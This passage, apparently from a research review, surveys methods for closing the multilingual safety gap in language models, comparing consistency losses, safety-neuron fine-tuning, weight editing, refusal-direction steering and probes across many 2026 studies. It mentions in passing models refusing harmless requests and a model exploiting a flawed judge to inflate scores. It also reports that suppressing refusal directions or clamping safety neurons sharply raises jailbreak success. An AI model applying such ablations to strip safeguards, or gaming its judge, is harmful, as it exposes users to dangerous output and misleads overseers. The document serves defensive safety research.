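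The original Qwen gave unsafe answers to 31% of the Swahili MultiJail prompts but failed to give safe answers to 94% of the Swahili prompts in the other test. Differences in the judge's instructions may explain much of this gap. For MultiJail, the judge could call an answer invalid if it was not a natural sentence or was unrelated to the question. For the other test, the judge scored answers out of ten, partly on whether they followed the user's instructions, so a garbled answer could count as unsafe. In one published example, the original model answers a Swahili prompt about which country to bomb by naming Kenya and then rambling about maize. Some of the rise in safe answers from 6% to 93% may come from replacing garbled answers rather than harmful ones.

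The replacement is often in English. After training, the model responds to the question about bombing by saying in English that the user seems to be writing in Swahili and should rephrase "in English or another language". The judge can count this as safe. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model often answers prompts in low-resource languages in English, and that it blocks harmful requests partly because of uncertainty about what they mean.

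The choice of layer probably causes this drift. The final-layer vector at the last prompt token determines the first token of the answer, so pulling the Swahili vector towards the English one also makes the answer more likely to start in English. The linear map weakens this effect because the loss then constrains only part of the vector.

The declines in general ability fit this explanation. Qwen's score on academic questions in English stayed at 76%, but its average in 14 other languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%. When the team removed the linear map, the safety rate rose to 98.1% and the multilingual score fell to 47.4%. A stricter loss, which penalises every pair of translations for the angle between them, gave the same safety rate and a multilingual score of 45.9%. Applying the original loss in the middle-to-late layers improved multilingual scores, though safety was highest in the last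 layers. Gemma was an exception: its multilingual score rose from 49.3% to 54.6% with the loss on the final layer. Bu and colleagues suggest that a stronger multilingual model withstands the changes better, which would explain a stable score but not a five-point gain.

One control raises doubts about what the loss teaches the model. Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text. The multilingual score dropped to 45.8%, but the safety rate did not fall (96.6%, compared with 95.9% for clean translations). They conclude that safety is a high-level property that tolerates noise. The same result would also appear if the model had learned something cruder than the meaning of each prompt, such as refusing any prompt in a weaker language that looks at all suspicious. The multilingual scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything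 outside English, but they come from exam questions, which don't sound dangerous. The paper reports no test on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Finding the parameters that languages share

The consistency loss can change every parameter, so it can also disturb abilities unrelated to safety. *Who Bridges Safety?*, from August 2026, confines the training to a small part of the MLPs that English refusals pass through. The paper identifies this part by comparing 802 harmful prompts and their refusals with 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, separately in each language.

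They first estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer. In every layer, they keep the neurons in the top 3% for refusals, except those also in the top 3% for ordinary answers. They then link two neurons in neighbouring layers if the two switch on together more consistently for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones, or if setting the earlier neuron to its average value on ordinary prompts changes the later one much more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons does. The linked neurons form the language's safety pathway, and the links also found in English form the shared pathway.

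To test whether the shared pathway matters, the team fixed its neurons at their values for ordinary prompts. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the attack success rate on translated AdvBench prompts from 32.5% to 91.7%, while fixing an equally large random set of neurons gave a rate of 32.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. These results agree with the large overlap that Poppi and colleagues found between the safety parameters of English and Chinese. However, disabling the whole pathway in Qwen3 raised the rate only to 82.7%, even though the whole pathway includes the shared part, so the size of these changes is only a rough guide to how much each part contributes.

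The researchers then trained the models on harmful prompts and refusals in English and in translation, updating only the parameters in the English pathway, less than 1% of the total. The attack success rate against Llama on MultiJail, averaged over five languages, fell from 34.9% to 4.6%. It fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. Scores on mathematics and academic questions barely changed.

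Choosing the right parameters matters more for some models than for others. Training an equally large random set of parameters on the same data gives a baseline. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, averaged over 12 languages.

| Model | Original | Random set | Full fine-tuning | Safety pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
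| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

In Llama, most of the improvement came from the data, since even the random set achieved it. In Gemma and Qwen3, the choice of parameters accounted for most of the improvement. In Qwen3, the rate stayed at 23.5% with only the 4,773 links between neurons that switch on together, and adding the remaining 265 links brought it down to 8.3%. Such a large improvement from so few extra links is surprising and needs to be replicated.

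Over-refusal changed little in two of the models. On XSTest, Llama's rate fell from 6.4% to 4.0% and Gemma's from 0.8% to 0.4%. Qwen3's rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, or from about 4 to 14 of the 250 safe prompts. XSTest is in English, so the models may refuse harmless requests at different rates in languages they handle less well.

### Why English examples alone did worse

If refusals in all languages pass through the same neurons, strengthening those neurons with English examples should be enough. The same study tested this by leaving out the translated examples, and the table gives the attack success rates.

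| Model and benchmark | Original | English examples only | English and weaker languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Training on English examples alone did worse than training on the mixture in all four comparisons. It also seems to have made Qwen3 less safe on MultiJail than before training. This is less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports a MultiJail figure of 28.1% for the untrained model, and English-only training would be a slight improvement on that.

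The authors explain the difference with a first-order approximation. Let *g*ₑ and *g*ₛ be the gradients of the English and Swahili safety losses with respect to the shared parameters. A small training step of size η, with weight α on the Swahili examples, changes the Swahili loss by about

−η(*g*ₛ · *g*ₑ + α‖*g*ₛ‖²)

The first term depends on whether the two languages need the same changes to the parameters they share. Two languages can use the same neurons and still need different changes to them. Suppose, for example, that *g*ₑ = (1, 0) and *g*ₛ = (−0.2, 1). Then *g*ₛ · *g*ₑ is −0.2, so training on English alone raises the Swahili loss by 0.2η. Adding Swahili examples with α = 1 contributes 1.04, so the Swahili loss instead falls by 0.84η.

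The second term is never negative, but it only reflects that training on Swahili helps with Swahili. To see whether the first term helps too, the team compared how strongly each shared neuron distinguishes harmful from ordinary prompts in English and in each weaker language. The patterns were similar in every language, and more so in those with more training text. This evidence is indirect because it compares activations rather than gradients. The mixture also probably contained more examples, which would give it an advantage regardless of language.

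A better test of transfer leaves out one language at a time. When the researchers trained Gemma on all the languages except the one they tested, the average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9% across the five languages tested this way. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% for Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. So a language can benefit without examples of its own, though the size of the benefit is hard to predict. The English-only results are discouraging for the proposal to erase language identity, because they suggest that refusals learned from English may fail to carry over even when training acts on parameters that the languages share.

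### Editing or masking the shared neurons

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, skip training and calculate the change to the weights in one step. They look for the change that brings the safety neurons' response to a harmful prompt in a weaker language closest to their response to the English version. A penalty keeps the neurons' response to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. This is a form of least squares, so it has an exact solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts fell from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. In two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, unsafe answers in Hebrew rose slightly, from 109 to 115 and from 39 to 46. The edit worked better on models already trained with MPO, with Qwen2.5-7B giving only 11 unsafe answers in Bengali.

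In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026; not the Xie who projected language means out of encoders) rank neurons by how differently they respond to harmful and harmless prompts in each of six languages, rather than starting from English. They keep the 0.12% to 0.15% that rank high in all six. Fine-tuning that can act only through these neurons reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail from 26.5% to 5.3%. Unrestricted fine-tuning of the same kind reduced it to 4.7%, but lowered the mathematics score from 47.0% to 38.1%, while the restricted version lowered that score only to 46.1%. With an equally small set of neurons chosen from English alone, the attack success rate was 6.8%, so requiring agreement between six languages helped only modestly. The rate also fell in five languages not used to choose the neurons, from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen3.

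### Closing the gap from the wrong side

Any method that rewards equal behaviour across languages can succeed by making the model behave worse in its stronger language. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, analysed this problem for different wordings and formats of a request. Their argument applies directly to languages, although they did not test them.

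Let *R*₁ be the error rate in English and *R*₂ the higher rate in Swahili. A common way to enforce invariance is to minimise the average error plus a penalty λ times the variance of the errors:

½(*R*₁ + *R*₂) + λ(*R*₁ − *R*₂)²/4

If training could adjust the two rates independently, the derivative with respect to *R*₁ would be ½[1 − λ(*R*₂ − *R*₁)]. When λ times the gap exceeds 1, the derivative is negative, so training raises the English error. With errors of 5% and 45%, this happens for any λ above 2.5. The penalty is zero whenever the two rates are equal, even if both are 45%.

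Bu and colleagues found a case of this kind when they compared their loss with SDRRL, an older method that trains a model on its own English answers and their translations. SDRRL raised Gemma's safety rate in Kurdish from 18.9% to 72.8% but lowered it in English from 95.6% to 51.1%. The variance between languages fell by 87%, which would look like a success to a developer who measured only the gap between languages, but the average safety rate over the ten languages fell from 81.8% to 71.9%. SDRRL has no variance penalty, and Gemma's general knowledge in English also got worse, so the cause was probably broader damage to the model.

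The remedy is to make the penalty one-sided. Wang and colleagues choose a version of each request whose answers a program can check, such as a multiple-choice question, and call it the anchor. For every other version *c*, the penalty is

(*R*𝒸 − sg[*R*ₐ])²

where *R*ₐ is the anchor's error. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat *R*ₐ as a fixed number. The penalty can then shrink only through changes to the other versions. Training might still affect the anchor indirectly, because all versions share the same parameters, but the penalty no longer pushes it towards worse answers.

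The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model handled correctly in every version.

| Training | Safety, familiar kinds of version | Safety, new kinds of version | Mathematics, familiar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with variance penalty | 35.4 | 8.8 | 60.7 |
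| GRPO with anchored penalty | 84.6 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The variance penalty was meant to raise the score but halved it. Across safety, moral questions and mathematics, the anchored penalty raised the average score for new kinds of version from 23.1% to 56.5%. In mathematics, neither penalty made much difference for familiar kinds of version, but the anchored one raised the score for new kinds from 40.7% to 61.1%. The variance penalty did far less damage in mathematics than in safety. Wang and colleagues say this is because a program can check most of the mathematics answers, so the versions differ less in reliability. The scores combine all the versions of a request, so they don't show whether the anchors themselves got worse under the variance penalty, as the theory predicts.

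The consistency loss of Bu and colleagues is symmetric too, since it pulls English towards Swahili as much as the reverse. The English safety loss seems to keep the model's behaviour in English stable, because neither the safety rate nor the general score in English fell. No similar loss protects general ability in the weaker languages, and Qwen's general ability in those languages declined. Another loss term could help, for example one that penalises any change in how the model answers ordinary Swahili questions.

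Using English as the anchor would also make a model less safe in any language where it is safer than in English, as Gemma-3-1B was in Hindi and Portuguese. The squared penalty pulls a version towards the anchor whether it scores higher or lower. Wang and colleagues want this, because a suspiciously good score on an answer that no program can check may mean that the model is exploiting a flaw in the judge. Applying the penalty only to languages that do worse than English would prevent the loss of safety.

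### When harm depends on place and culture

All these methods assume that a request deserves the same decision in every language. Critics object that harm depends partly on local law and custom, and that the language of a request helps indicate which customs apply. Chinese safety tests, for instance, include political sensitivity, a category that *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes as absent from English benchmarks. A model that had to make the same decision in both languages would have to avoid political questions in English or answer them in Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues mention ML-Bench, a benchmark whose standards in 14 languages come from regional regulations. They also report that some harms change meaning in translation, in which case a consistency loss would train the model to treat prompts with different meanings alike.

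Much of what researchers call cultural harm does not conflict with invariance, though. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) gives the example of a question that assumes that Bengalis exploit the poor. The question insults one community, but it is as insulting in English as in Bengali, and the model should handle it the same way in both. However, a model trained on English examples may not recognise the insult.

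People may phrase a universally harmful request with local idioms or references that a literal translation lacks, so a model trained on translations could miss it. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated harmful prompts from the Do-Not-Answer dataset and had native speakers correct the translations. Native speakers then rewrote each prompt as people in their community would put it, keeping the harmful intent.

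For each language, they took the average vector of the harmful prompts at layer 16 and subtracted that of harmless prompts. They did the same in English and used the result, *r*ₑ, as the refusal direction. If *r* is the difference in the other language, the share of the English signal that it retains is

(*r* · *r*ₑ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts move the model as far along this direction as they do in English. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, all with seven or eight billion parameters, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3% for literal translations and 27.7% for localised prompts.

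Localising the prompts made little difference. The differences *r* from the literal and localised versions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. Averaged over models and languages, the probability that an answer began with a standard refusal was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. In these models the language itself appears to be the main obstacle, and local phrasing adds very little.

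The cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because both vectors are computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. Anything that sets those prompts apart from both versions, such as topic or length, makes the two vectors more alike. Refusals are also so rare here that they can't fall much further, so local phrasing might matter more in a model that reliably refuses literal translations. Oppong and colleagues also caution that their method shows only correlations, and that the models split Amharic into so many fragments that the vectors may be distorted before any safety processing begins.

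Since the localised prompts keep the original intent, the study leaves open what a model should do when the standards themselves differ. The usual reply is that invariance need only cover requests that are harmful everywhere, such as asking how to poison a water supply. Separating these requests from the rest seems feasible, at least for clear cases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a collection of adversarial prompts by Aakanksha and colleagues that distinguishes global harms from local ones. A developer could apply the consistency loss to prompts about global harms and train on the local ones separately in each language.

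Language is a poor guide to local standards. Swahili speakers live under the laws of Kenya, Tanzania and several other countries, and English speakers under those of many more. When the right answer depends on the country, the model would do better to use the location the user has given, or to ask for it. Language is still a useful clue when nothing else is available, as when a user asks for the emergency number without saying where they are.

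Training on a restricted set of prompts can still affect the model's answers to other questions, because the consistency loss changes vectors that the model also uses for those questions. Han, Agrawal and Briakou found that bringing languages closer together made Gemma lose some of its cultural knowledge. To test whether the same happens here, a developer could train the model only on universally harmful prompts, then ask it questions whose correct answers differ between countries and check whether its answers have moved closer to the ones it gives in English.

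## Whether the model fails to recognise harm or fails to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it but failed to refuse. Removing language identity can do little in the first case. In the second case, language identity could be what prevents the refusal, but so could a weak internal signal of harm or a late processing step that differs between languages. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by testing whether harm can be detected in the model's internal state and whether changing that state restores refusals.

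### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues, who built PolyRefuse, subtracted the average vector of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, separately in each language. They repeated this at several layers and token positions and kept the difference that had the greatest effect on refusal. The result is therefore both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction.

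Suppressing the English direction made models comply far more often with harmful requests in all 14 languages. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had nearly the same effect. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English one added, Gemma-2-9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages. Yoruba was the exception, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

If refusals in German, Thai and English all depend on one direction, they can't depend mainly on features of a single language. This is evidence against the claim that safety training ties refusal to the training languages. But the team computed each direction only from harmful prompts that the model already tended to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that refusals in different languages depend on the same direction when they happen, but it doesn't explain why other harmful prompts fail to activate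 that direction.

The team attributes those failures to the model poorly separating harmful from harmless prompts in languages other than English. Each table cell gives the silhouette score for grouping prompts by harmfulness, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 / 1.9 | 0.22 / 3.5 | 0.24 / 10.0 | 0.23 / 11.9 | 0.32 / 82.9 |
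| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 / 9.6 | 0.24 / 13.5 | 0.21 / 21.0 | 0.20 / 14.9 | 0.29 / 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 / 0.4 | 0.29 / 1.4 | 0.28 / 4.5 | 0.28 / 3.1 | 0.23 / 56.6 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba doesn't fit. In Llama, Yoruba prompts are better separated than German ones, yet the model complies with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The silhouette score measures distance in every direction, including those unrelated to refusal, and doesn't account for where the two groups lie relative to the point at which the model starts refusing.

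Another of the team's results suggests that the position of a prompt's vector affects whether the model refuses it. The vectors of harmful prompts that the model answered lay between those of refused prompts and those of harmless ones. Moving them toward the refused prompts by the average difference between the two groups restored refusal in nearly all cases.

### Languages whose own direction has little effect

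Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment in October with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. For each language, the table gives the silhouette score and the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused before and after Ivanova added the English direction.

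| Language | Silhouette score | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 95 | not reported |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 75 | 99 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 8 | 57 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 12 | 59 |

Here separation and refusal are much more closely related. Ivanova found that suppressing directions taken from English and Belarusian weakened refusal in nearly every language, while suppressing those taken from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in their own languages. Suppressing the Bashkir direction raised refusals in Bashkir from 12% to 28%.

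The result is less absolute than the paper's summary suggests, because suppressing the Tajik direction reduced refusals in Belarusian from about 75% to 28%. The model refuses only 8% of harmful Tajik requests to begin with, so suppression can't lower that rate much, and the tests on English and Belarusian are the informative ones.

The directions are probably weak because a difference between two averages is mostly noise when the two groups overlap. At the layer where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of −0.01. The Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one in later layers, and the Tajik direction was more similar to it in earlier layers. The translations add some uncertainty because the check on them relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

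The table's final column supports the view that the model recognises harm but fails to act on it, because the later layers can produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik when something supplies the signal. Without figures for harmless prompts, though, part of the rise in refusals could be indiscriminate. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) adds that refusal is universal only in models whose safety and language features overlap little.

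### Scores that still rank harm but fall too low

Aziz, Hanif and Koto made the most detailed case for the action account in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, from June 2026. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, into ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). On average, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource languages, where they also refused about 10% of harmless prompts.

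The team computed a single harmfulness direction *v*, of length 1, from the ten high-resource languages. A prompt with vector *h* then has the harmfulness score

*s* = *h* · *v*

In most of the low-resource languages, a random harmful prompt scored above a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model refused few harmful prompts. But harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages. Adding *v* to the vectors restored refusals in many cases, though prompts in weaker languages needed a larger addition. This is what one would expect if the model recognises the harm but the score stays too low to trigger a refusal.

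The team then built a repair that leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction in each high-resource language and use singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that best summarise them.
2. Describe each prompt by its ten coordinates along these directions, and train a logistic classifier on prompts from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language.
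3. Use the same examples to choose the threshold above which the classifier calls a prompt harmful.
4. While the model answers, add a fixed multiple of *v* if the classifier calls the prompt harmful, and remove the component along *v* if it calls the prompt harmless.

The team measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods that they adapted to the same data.

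| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Classifier with 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST with the same data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer with the same data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The margin over the two baselines makes the method look more effective than it is, because neither baseline improved on the unmodified models. The method's net gain of 20.5 points over them is a better measure. Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Scores on academic questions hardly changed, and answers took 1% to 2% longer to generate.

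Llama needed the examples from the target language, because without them the classifier made it less selective than before. Examples from a different low-resource language worked almost as well in Gemma but much less well in Llama. Low-resource languages therefore sometimes need the same correction, but not always.

The failures that remained after the repair had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had classified the prompt as harmless in 94% of them. In Qwen, it had correctly classified the prompt as harmful in 68% of them, but the model still didn't refuse after the team added *v*. The classifier detected 84% of the harmful Amharic prompts in Qwen, but the model refused only 32%. A better threshold can't fix failures on prompts the classifier already detected. Some of these failures may not be dangerous answers, because the judge counted garbled output as a failure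 to refuse.

The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made the opposite error, labelling answers as refusals when they weren't. In a check of 600 answers, people disagreed with 32 of its 146 refusal labels. The absolute refusal rates are therefore probably too high, though the rankings by harmfulness score don't depend on the judge.

The repair also worked on prompts that were not literal translations. IndoSafety contains harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, and native speakers wrote or edited many of the requests. The refusal rate, measured only on harmful prompts, rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama.

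### Raising the signal without a classifier

The classifier matters because a model can't tell from a stronger harm signal that someone added it artificially. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, skipped the classifier and set a minimum level for every prompt:

*h′* = *h* + max(0, α − *h* · *v*) *v*

The direction *v* is taken from English prompts. Any score below α moves up to α, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

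How often the model also refused harmless requests varied greatly between models. Mistral-7B's refusal rate for harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, rose by 75 points, and it refused 6% of the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B's rate rose by 81 points, but it refused every harmless request. Replacing *v* with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder disturbed Llama's output less, though Faruna did not measure how many harmless requests this version refused.

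Many apparent refusals in the smaller models were statements that the model was unsure of the language. A single annotator checked 128 answers and found that these statements outnumbered real refusals in the models with seven or eight billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-70B, most flagged answers in Yoruba and Igala were real refusals that identified the harm.

In Arabic, however, the steering lowered refusals by 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 10 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Faruna concludes that the models represent safety along a different direction in Arabic. But the English direction also worked in Arabic in the PolyRefuse experiments, so Faruna's choice of layer or prompts may have caused the drop.

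### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda challenge the evidence that weaker languages preserve the representation of harm. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in topic and phrasing, so a direction could separate the two groups without capturing harm. On a similar set, even a classifier given only the length of each prompt ranked 69% of pairs correctly.

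The probe, trained on English, did much worse in low-resource languages, including Swahili, when the harmless prompts came from XSTest. In Amharic, its chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one fell from 97.7% to 56.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The average drop in Qwen2.5-7B was 1.7 points in high-resource languages, 4.2 in medium-resource ones and 27.6 in low-resource ones. Aya-Expanse-8B showed nearly the same pattern.

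Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main cause. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, but the losses were 20.8, 3.9 and 1.9 points respectively. Languages whose words the model splits into more tokens tended to lose more, which accounted for about half of the effect of resource level. Nine languages are too few to tell which factor matters more.

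The experiment weakens the case that the model recognises harm but fails to act on it, but doesn't rule this out. A probe trained on English can fail in Amharic because the model doesn't represent the harm, or because it represents harm along a different direction or at a different layer. Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English, and Ivanova's results for Bashkir suggest that the best layer can differ between languages.

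Ifebi and colleagues trained separate probes in each language, which addresses this. Their probes failed to detect harm only in the weakest languages. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one with the same structure and length, replacing only the harmful phrase, so that "inciting violence" became "encouraging peace". The replaced phrases still differ obviously in wording, so this is an easier test than XSTest.

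The directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts also differed between languages. For languages in the lowest tier, they were nearly perpendicular to the English ones, and even French, Spanish, German and Chinese averaged 40° to 65° away. These angles partly reflect noise, because the team computed them from probe weights that have thousands of entries but were fitted to a few hundred prompts. The team looked for cases in which the model represented harm strongly but something suppressed the refusal signal, and found none. In most cases, both the representation of harm and the refusal signal were weaker than in English.

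Some models have trouble even understanding the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested whether models could write English summaries of harmful goals. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals written in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those written in four lower-resource languages. The other models tested recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages. A model that recovers only 10% of the goals probably doesn't recognise harm well, although it might detect that a request is harmful without being able to summarise it.

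The two accounts therefore seem to apply to different cases. When a model is moderately competent in the language and the harm is obvious, it often recognises the harm but fails to act on it. As its competence in the language falls or the harm becomes harder to spot, it also fails to recognise the harm.

### A shared harm signal and a late step that differs by language

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan traced how a harmful prompt leads to a refusal in Sarvam-30B. This mixture-of-experts model supports English and the major Indian languages and writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 100 pairs of harmful requests and similar harmless ones, in English and five Indian languages.

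At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions of English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. But the signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the distance between the average harmful and harmless prompts was 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English.

Refusal developed in later layers and along a different direction. Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's internal states when it refused and when it complied. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and its magnitude grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) had already reported this kind of separation in other models.

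The late layers also seemed to handle harm differently in each language. At each layer, the researchers listed the ten experts (subnetworks) whose use varied most with whether a prompt was harmful. They then compared the English list with each Indian language's list, dividing the number of shared experts by the number of distinct experts across both. This overlap averaged 0.43 at layer 11, or about six shared experts out of ten, and 0.03 at layer 18, no more than chance. The overlap fell in the same way in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

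Kompella and Mahajan propose this divergence as a possible cause of the refusal gap. But the lists could also diverge because no expert at layer 18 responds much to harm in any language. Each list would then be mostly noise, and they would overlap only at chance level. Comparing two lists made from separate halves of the English prompts would show whether this is the case.

The steering experiment suggests that the late layers are not the main obstacle, because they could produce refusals in the Indian languages when the harm signal was strong enough. Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10. Adding it once had no effect on the output, because the change faded within about two layers. When they added it for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction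 of the same size restored refusals for about 13% of those harmful requests.

The samples were small, with 95% intervals of 50% to 78% for the restored refusals and 1% to 13% for the harmless prompts. The model's written reasoning may also have helped the steering work. When the prompt was in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in the reasoning were still plain Latin script, mostly English. Steering during generation therefore acted largely on English text, and it might have less effect in a model that answers without reasoning first.

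The late layers suppress refusals to some extent. An attention component at layer 18 worked against refusal, and halving its output restored 54% of the missed refusals. With this change, the model wrongly refused one of 35 harmless requests and became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Strengthening the experts that promote refusal damaged fluency much more.

### What erasure could repair

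An example with invented numbers shows which of these problems mean-centring could solve. Suppose a middle layer gives every prompt a harm score. In English, harmful prompts score +2 and harmless ones −2. In Swahili, harmful prompts score −0.5 and harmless ones −2.5.

Scores are lower overall in Swahili than in English, with a mean of −1.5 instead of 0. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is also narrower, at 2 instead of 4. Subtracting the Swahili mean removes this offset but leaves the gap at 2.

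| Scores | English, harmful | English, harmless | Swahili, harmful | Swahili, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| After centring | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

If the model refuses above a threshold of 0, centring solves the problem, but if the threshold is 1.5, the model still answers the harmful Swahili prompts after centring. Both thresholds perfectly separate harmful from harmless English prompts, so English safety training could have produced either.

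Doubling the centred Swahili scores would get the harmful prompts past 1.5, but it wouldn't make the two groups easier to tell apart. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model with a threshold of 0 after centring makes the wrong decision on about 16% of Swahili prompts and 2% of English ones. Doubling the Swahili scores also doubles their spread, so the error rate stays at 16%. Yet a random harmful Swahili prompt still outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time. A model can therefore make many errors even when its ranking figures are high, like those of Aziz and colleagues.

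Real models show both problems. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili prompts in Llama had negative scores along the English refusal direction, but the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was still 27% of its English size. On the scale of the example, that is a gap of about 1.1, and centring would raise the harmful prompts to roughly 0.55. In Qwen2.5, the difference for Hausa was only about 1% of its English size. Centring would put harmful Hausa prompts at 0.02 and harmless ones at −0.02, too close to tell apart if individual prompts vary at all. In Sarvam-30B, the difference for the Indian languages was 59% to 67% of its English size.

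The results of Aziz and colleagues don't show how much of the shortfall in low-resource languages is an offset, where harmful and harmless prompts score lower by the same amount, and how much is a narrower gap between them. A lower threshold helps in both cases. Their plots show the drop most clearly for harmful prompts, which suggests that the gap narrows too. Reporting separate average scores for harmful and harmless prompts in each language would distinguish the two effects.

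When the problem is an offset, centring changes more than it needs to, because lowering the Swahili threshold from 0 to −1.5 would give the same decisions. The calibrated classifier makes a similar correction using 64 examples, about as many as are needed to estimate the Swahili mean along a single direction. It does not change the many other directions that carry language identity.

Neither centring nor a wider gap fixes a language-specific step near the output. Suppose the late layers multiply the harm score by 1 in English and by 0.2 in Swahili, and the model refuses if the result exceeds 0.5. If centring gives harmful Swahili prompts a score of 1, the result is 0.2. Doubling the score as well raises the result only to 0.4, so the model answers the prompts in both cases.

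Erasing language identity in the middle layers might not remove that factor of 0.2, because later layers can make the language readable again, as they do in Sarvam-30B. Erasing it in the late layers could remove the factor, but those layers also need language identity to choose the words of the answer.

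## What happens to the output language when safety features are changed

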